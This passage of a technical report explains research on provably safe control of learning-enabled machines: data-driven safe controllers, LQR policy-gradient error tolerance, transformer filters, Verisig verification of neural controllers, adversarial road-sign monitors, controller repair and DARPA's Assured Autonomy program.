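where ∇· is the divergence and *h* is a function that is nonnegative exactly on the unsafe set. Where *ρ* is zero, the condition reduces to the requirement that *ρ* increase. The unknowns *ρ* and *ψ* never multiply each other, so the problem is convex and standard software can solve it. The controller is then *u* = *ψ*/*ρ*.

This condition has to hold for every system in the region and every disturbance. Treating all the unknown coefficients as extra variables would make the calculation very large. The paper uses duality, a standard result about linear inequalities, to remove these variables. For a small system with two state variables, this cuts the largest matrix in the calculation from 969 rows to 10.

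Zheng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one with two state variables and one with three, using 80 data points in each. In both, some paths entered the unsafe set without control, and the method found a controller that provably kept all paths out. They also designed a controller for the first system from the same data without accounting for disturbances during operation. It was safe in undisturbed runs, but some paths entered the unsafe set when the disturbance was applied. If a machine will face disturbances such as gusts or bumps, the controller design therefore needs to account for them as well as for noise in the data.

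The method requires the degree of the polynomials, a firm bound on the noise and, like the Texas method, measured rates of change. If the software finds no solution, a safe controller may still exist, because the search covers only polynomials up to a chosen degree. The guarantee covers only avoidance, and steering the system to a destination was left for future work.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

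Many reinforcement learning systems use policy gradients. They estimate how a small change to the controller would affect the cost, then adjust the controller to lower the cost. The estimates come from trials or simulations, so they contain errors. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025), supported by the CLEVR-AI grant, analyzes how such errors affect learning. Its test case is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classic problem in which the machine is linear and the cost adds up the squares of the state and the control. Engineers can calculate the best controller for a known machine, so they can compare the learned controller with it.

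In Sontag's simplest example the machine is *ẋ* = *u*, starting from *x* = 1, and the controller is *u* = −*kx*. The total cost is

*L*(*k*) = (1 + *k*²)/(2*k*),

which is lowest at *k* = 1, where it equals 1. The slope of the cost is ½(1 − 1/*k*²). When *k* is too large, the slope is positive and the learner reduces *k*.

Suppose the learner always underestimates the slope by 0.1. It settles where the true slope is 0.1, at *k* = 1.12, and the cost is only 0.6% above the minimum. If the error is 0.3, it settles at *k* = 1.58 and the cost is 11% above the minimum. The true slope never reaches 0.5, so if the error is 0.5 or more, the estimated slope is always negative. The learner then keeps increasing *k*, and both *k* and the cost grow without limit.

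Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2023) proved in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* that the general LQR problem behaves similarly. If the errors stay below some threshold, the learner ends up near the best controller, and smaller errors bring it closer. If it also starts with a stable controller, every controller it tries along the way is stable, which is valuable when learning on a real machine.

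The paper also corrects Sontag's *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021), which claimed a stronger property of the slope that would have covered errors of any size. The example with *k* shows why the slope cannot have that property. These proofs treat learning as a continuous flow, but software adjusts a controller in separate steps. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (2025) addresses the stepwise case.

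Stability is less than safety, however. An LQR problem has no walls, and a stable controller may swing far from zero before it settles.

### A transformer in place of a filter

Most controllers cannot measure the full state and have to work from a few noisy readings. A filter uses past readings to estimate the state or predict the next reading. For linear systems with known equations and normally distributed noise, the best filter is the Kalman filter, which dates from around 1960.

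Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) asked in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, could predict a system's behavior without its equations. The paper comes largely from Michigan and lists CLEVR-AI among its funders. The researchers trained a small transformer on 50-step runs from 20,000 random linear systems, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. After about 20 readings from a new system, the transformer predicted as well as a Kalman filter given the exact equations. It also beat an extended Kalman filter, the standard version for nonlinear systems, on simulated quadrotors of unknown mass and size.

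When the researchers changed a system's equations mid-run, the prediction error jumped and took about 50 steps to recover. This was slower than learning a system from scratch, because the transformer's input still contained readings from before the change. The same problem would arise with a damaged aircraft.

Balim and colleagues prove that the transformer's average error approaches the best that any transformer of its kind could achieve. Their bound on the gap roughly halves each time the amount of training data quadruples. The theorem assumes that the new system is stable and comes from the same population as the training systems. In their experiments, the transformer did worse on systems in which the effects of past disturbances fade slowly, and on systems unlike those in training. A safety proof would also need a bound on the largest error, not just the average.

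In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand, using the known equations, and proved that even in the worst case its estimates stay within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's at all times. They needed a separate proof for the closed loop, because a small error in the estimate changes the control, which changes the next reading, and the differences could build up. They showed that the machine's path stays close to the one it would follow under the standard controller. They left open whether training would find such weights.

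### What each approach has to assume

An override works with any learner, which is its great advantage over designing a controller from data. But it has to be cautious, so the car's override takes over 53.5 m from the wall even if the brakes that day could stop the car in 35 m. An override also needs a backup action that is always available. A car can brake and a quadrotor can climb, but an airplane cannot stop in mid-air. Someone also has to compute the safe set, usually from a model.

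In *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022), Shen, Bichuch and Mallada of Johns Hopkins tried to find the states from which a machine will settle at its resting point, without needing a model of the machine. Their algorithms sample short runs that start inside a candidate set and correct the set whenever a run fails to return to it in time. Under mild conditions, if every run returns, every state in the set eventually leads to rest. But a run may leave the set before it returns, and the theorem does not rule out a collision while it is outside.

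Design from data can be less cautious, because the controller is built for the systems that the measurements allow and nobody has to interrupt it. So far, the proofs cover only polynomial systems with a few variables and linear systems with a particular cost function. They also apply only to the machine as it was when it produced the data, so a runtime monitor would still be needed to detect wear. Sznaier told Ramjug that the aim was AI that can "guarantee that under no conditions will humans be harmed", but each of these theorems holds only under certain assumptions, most of which concern noise or dynamics that an engineer cannot fully check in advance.

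The two approaches could be combined. Zheng and colleagues' method produces a set of states and a controller that keeps the state inside that set for every system consistent with the data, which is what a Simplex switch needs from its backup. A learner could act freely within the set and hand control to the backup near the edge, with enough margin for the time between checks. The paper's simulations did not include a learner, so they did not test this combination.

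## Checking trained networks, and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

In the Navy project, researchers design each controller together with its proof. Engineers often train a neural network first and ask afterward whether it is safe. The Army grant paid for research on checking these trained networks, as part of a wider project on machines that learn more like children do.

Lee, Bastani and colleagues proposed *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks* to the Army. The proposal contrasted young children, who form concepts and keep testing them, with learning systems that train on millions of labeled images. Such systems may fail on a picture that an enemy has altered, and also on one taken at night or through a dusty lens. The Pennsylvania engineers therefore worked with Julia Parish-Morris, a developmental psychologist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

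The project had three research thrusts. Osbert Bastani led the work on learning concepts, such as shape, that stay the same when an image changes. Eric Eaton led the work on adapting to new surroundings, and James Weimer led verification and monitoring. The University of Pennsylvania's *Team & Tasks* also lists a fourth thrust, under Insup Lee, for integration and tests on robots.

The project has ended, and some of the results in the University of Pennsylvania's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* fall outside autonomy. TRAQ, for example, deals with hallucination in language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Other results concern multilingual guardrails for language models and how these models reason about tables. The verification and monitoring work is most directly relevant to autonomy.

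### From a neuron to a differential equation

By 2018, software could bound a network's output for a whole range of inputs, but it could not compute what a machine would then do with that output. Tools such as Flow* could compute reachable sets for machines described by differential equations, but they did not handle networks. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) rewrote the network as differential equations so that the network and the machine could be analyzed together.

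Their method applies to networks built from smooth units such as the sigmoid. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z*, and outputs *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. The slope of this function depends only on its value:

*σ*′ = *σ*(1 − *σ*).

Now let an artificial clock *t* run from 0 to 1, and let *y*(*t*) = *σ*(*tz*). Then

*ẏ* = *zy*(1 − *y*), with *y*(0) = ½,

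and when the clock reaches 1, *y* equals the neuron's output. If *z* = 2, *y* climbs from 0.5 to 0.88. If all we know is that *z* lies between 1 and 2, *y* ends between 0.73 and 0.88.

Verisig runs all the neurons in a layer at once, resets the clock, and feeds their final values to the next layer. The last layer produces a command, and the machine moves under it until the next measurement, when the cycle repeats. Flow* can then analyze the whole loop as a single system of smooth motion and sudden resets.

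Flow* encloses the possible states in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached. The polynomials record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a state *x* is between 1 and 2 and the controller subtracts half of it. The new state is between 0.5 and 1, but a calculation that ignored this dependence would subtract something between 0.5 and 1 from something between 1 and 2, and get a range from 0 to 1.5. Over many steps, this widening could make a safe controller impossible to verify.

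One test was Mountain Car, a standard learning problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Researchers usually count the problem as solved if a controller's average score over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position. They divided the positions into 13 slices and proved this for 12. In the remaining slice, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88. They also proved that a simulated quadrotor would stay within 0.32 m of its planned path and so miss nearby obstacles.

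A later version, described in *Verisig 2.0* by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, limits the growth of the error intervals and runs calculations in parallel. They reported that on ten benchmarks it gave tighter results than three other tools and ran up to 268 times faster than one of them.

### A racing car in a shiny hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried the original Verisig on a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They trained networks in simulation, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, to turn readings from 21, 41 or 61 beams into a steering angle. The car drove around a square of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. The specification was that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get around the first corner.

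The sensor caused most of the difficulty. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a beam near a corner might land on either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of beams. Verisig completed the proof for 7 of the 12 networks with 21 beams. For one network with 41 beams, it finished 98 of 100 slices of the starting strip, averaging 3.3 hours each. It could not verify either network with 61 beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network, and the rest to the car and its sensor.

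The researchers then drove each of the 12 networks ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. Networks with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and those without one in 45 of 50 (90%), although Ivanov and colleagues write that verification correlated strongly with safe performance in this setting.

With the surfaces uncovered, only 76 of the 120 runs were safe. A shiny surface can deflect a beam, so the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. Two verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs, while two that Verisig had failed to verify crashed in only 4 of 20. The training algorithm mattered more than whether a network had been verified. Networks trained with one algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with the other were safe in 22 of 60.

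The proofs were correct for a car whose sensor never loses a beam. When the researchers deleted five beams near the corner in simulation, the simulated cars crashed in much the same way as the real ones. A better sensor model could therefore have revealed the danger in advance, but would not have removed it, because neither training algorithm produced a network that could handle the missing beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 follow-up, uses real scans from the car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

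### A monitor for altered road signs

A runtime monitor can check for problems that the proof did not cover. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) detects adversarial images by compressing each image slightly, which tends to change a classifier's output much more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, adapted the monitor to video of road signs with misleading stickers, and brightened the images instead of compressing them.

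The classifier gives each possible label *c* a probability, *g*(*c*) for the original image and *g*′(*c*) for the brightened one. The monitor measures the difference as

*D* = Σ *g*(*c*) log[*g*(*c*)/*g*′(*c*)],

repeats the calculation with *g* and *g*′ exchanged, and takes the smaller result. Suppose there are two labels, and brightening moves the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%. The result is about 0.04. If they move to 20% and 80%, it is 1.15. One of the classifiers in the study had an alarm threshold of 0.43. On the images that the researchers used to choose this threshold, the monitor caught 80% of altered signs and raised false alarms on 19% of clean ones.

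For video, the monitor checks every frame and takes a majority vote. The researchers used a phone to film clean signs and signs altered with stickers while approaching from about 15 m away. The classifier read the altered stop signs correctly in only 1.6% of frames. The monitor's errors on these videos were as follows.

| Sign | False alarms, one frame | False alarms, vote over all frames so far | Missed attacks, one frame | Missed attacks, vote over all frames so far |
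|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12.6% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Speed limit 35 | 14.6% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Yield | 7.4% | 0% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

Kaur and colleagues prove that voting helps if there are enough frames, the monitor is right more than half the time, and its errors are independent. With independent errors, a vote over about 30 frames would miss the altered yield sign less than once in 1,000 times. It actually missed the sign 9.8% of the time, and more often when the vote included every frame. Successive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, so the monitor tends to repeat its mistakes.

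The monitor takes 0.018 seconds per image, fast enough for a camera that takes 55 images a second. The stickers in this test were designed to fool the classifier, not the monitor, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could look for stickers that still worked after brightening. An alarm does not identify the sign, so the car would still need a safe way to respond.

### Repairing a controller without breaking it

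When verification or testing finds a failure, engineers can retrain the network, but correcting its behavior from one starting point may make its behavior from another worse. To prevent this, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm called ISAR, described in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. They tested it mainly on a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds.

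ISAR divides the starting positions and headings into small regions and uses Verisig to find the regions from which success is certain. It then makes random changes to the network's weights. It favors changes that improve a failing region and rejects any that cause a failure in sample runs from the protected regions. At the end, Verisig checks every region again.

Of the 2,000 regions, 141 had a proof at the start, 896 contained a known failure, and 963 had neither. ISAR repaired 730 of the failing regions and kept all 141 proofs. The same random search without protection also repaired 730 but lost nine proofs. On Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, while the unprotected search repaired 189 but lost 29 proofs.

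A region counted as "repaired" if 100 sample runs from it all succeeded. After the repair, Verisig could prove success for only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions, or about 9%. ISAR improved the controller a great deal, but most of the improvement was shown only by testing.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

The underwater vehicle came from a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military technology projects at companies as well as universities. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the goal as "continual assurance". Engineers make a provisional case for a system's safety at design time, then monitor and update that case as the system and its surroundings change. Earlier approaches assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

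DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (January 2020) reported that the first phase of Assured Autonomy had recently ended after 18 months, which suggests that the program started around the middle of 2018. The Pentagon's operational test office still listed the program in May 2022, according to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022).

The research covered verification at design time, monitoring during operation, assurance cases, and software to tie them together. Teams applied it to three kinds of vehicle:

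- **Air:** Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on taxiing aircraft.
- **Land:** HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle center worked on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle.
- **Sea:** Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor.

Collins Aerospace also led a team with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The team worked on assurance cases that a computer can check and on generating runtime monitors automatically.

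The Boeing test shows how the parts work together. An aircraft controlled by learned components had to follow the centerline of a taxiway and avoid obstacles. At design time, the Berkeley team used its VerifAI toolkit to model the system and look for failures. During operation, a monitor checked for abnormal inputs and a safety routine selected the response. The teams tested the system in simulation and then on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the aircraft went around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. DARPA does not report the number of trials or the failure rate, so the test shows that the response can work but not how reliably.

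Vanderbilt's project went furthest in connecting the evidence to an assurance case. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai describes an assurance case for an underwater vehicle as a tree, with broad safety claims at the top and claims that rest directly on evidence at the bottom. That evidence can include test results, such as how far the vehicle strayed from its ideal path. The software also records which data and network version produced each result, so engineers can trace the evidence after retraining.

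Vanderbilt's monitors measure how unusual each new input is. They compare it with examples held back from training and compute the fraction *p* that are at least as unusual. One method multiplies the factors ½*p*^(−½) from successive inputs. An input with *p* = 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.71, while one with *p* = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so three inputs in a row with *p* = 0.01 multiply the product by 125. If the inputs are independent and still resemble the training data, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a high product is strong evidence of a change. But consecutive camera images are not independent, so the monitor needs extra steps before this guarantee applies.

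DARPA collected the program's software on a public website, the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*, for commercial and military use. Researchers have used some of the tools. Lu and colleagues used Verisig in 2023, and *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) cites it. This research use is not evidence that manufacturers have adopted the tools.

### How the two programs overlap

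MURI pays universities for basic research, while Assured Autonomy paid mixed teams from companies and universities to build tools and demonstrate them on vehicles. The programs partly overlapped, with Assured Autonomy beginning at about the same time as the Texas grant and before the Army and Navy awards.

The closest overlap in people is at Pennsylvania. Lee and Weimer, who led the Army project and its verification thrust, both co-wrote the original Verisig paper. It was published before the Army award and credits DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, but not the MURI. The University of Pennsylvania summary lists later gains in Verisig's precision and scale among the Army project's results, although Verisig 2.0 also credits DARPA. The underwater test in the ISAR paper comes from the DARPA program, but the Army and the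 National Science Foundation funded the paper.

The Texas team also has ties to both programs through its F-16 poster and its reachability software. The link to the Navy grant is weaker. Berkeley took part in both that grant and the DARPA program, but that alone doesn't make them a shared project.

No public document seems to connect the programs formally. A DARPA program inspired the Army project's robot tests, according to the project's summary, but that program was L2M, on lifelong learning. Researchers used the same ideas and software under several grants at once, but that does not show that either program produced the other.

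### Larger networks and an incomplete world

The main objection to this research is that a proof covers a model and a specification but not the real world, as the wet road and the shiny hallway showed. The methods also scale poorly. Verisig had difficulty handling 41 distance readings, while even the road sign images, at 32 by 32 pixels in color, contain 3,072 numbers each.

Researchers have made progress on scale. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reports faster verification and tighter reachable sets than six other tools. Karsai describes a check of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, that took about ten minutes on one processor core. But the check showed only that the classification would stay the same under noise scaled by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, a far smaller disturbance than dust on a lens. It also covered only the classifier, not a vehicle whose movements would change the next image.

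Another approach avoids analyzing the network. In a Vanderbilt demonstration, a network steered a racing car from camera images while separate software computed the set of positions the car could reach under the network's latest command. If this reachable set touched an obstacle, a backup controller took over, as in the Simplex architecture. Like other overrides, this method works with any network but needs a correct model of the car. In this case it also needs the positions of the obstacles, and if a camera supplies them, the problem of perception returns.

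Monitors and assurance cases address the gap between the model and the real world most directly, because both are ways to check the model's assumptions. They can reduce the gap but not close it. A monitor detects only changes that show up in its measurements, and it makes errors of its own.

These problems remained open in 2025 and 2026. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) concerns controllers that do not know the machine's exact state. Systems increasingly share large vision models for perception, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a weakness in one model can spread to every system built on it. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that AI now writes software proofs at scale, but a proof about code does not supply a correct model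 of a vehicle's surroundings.
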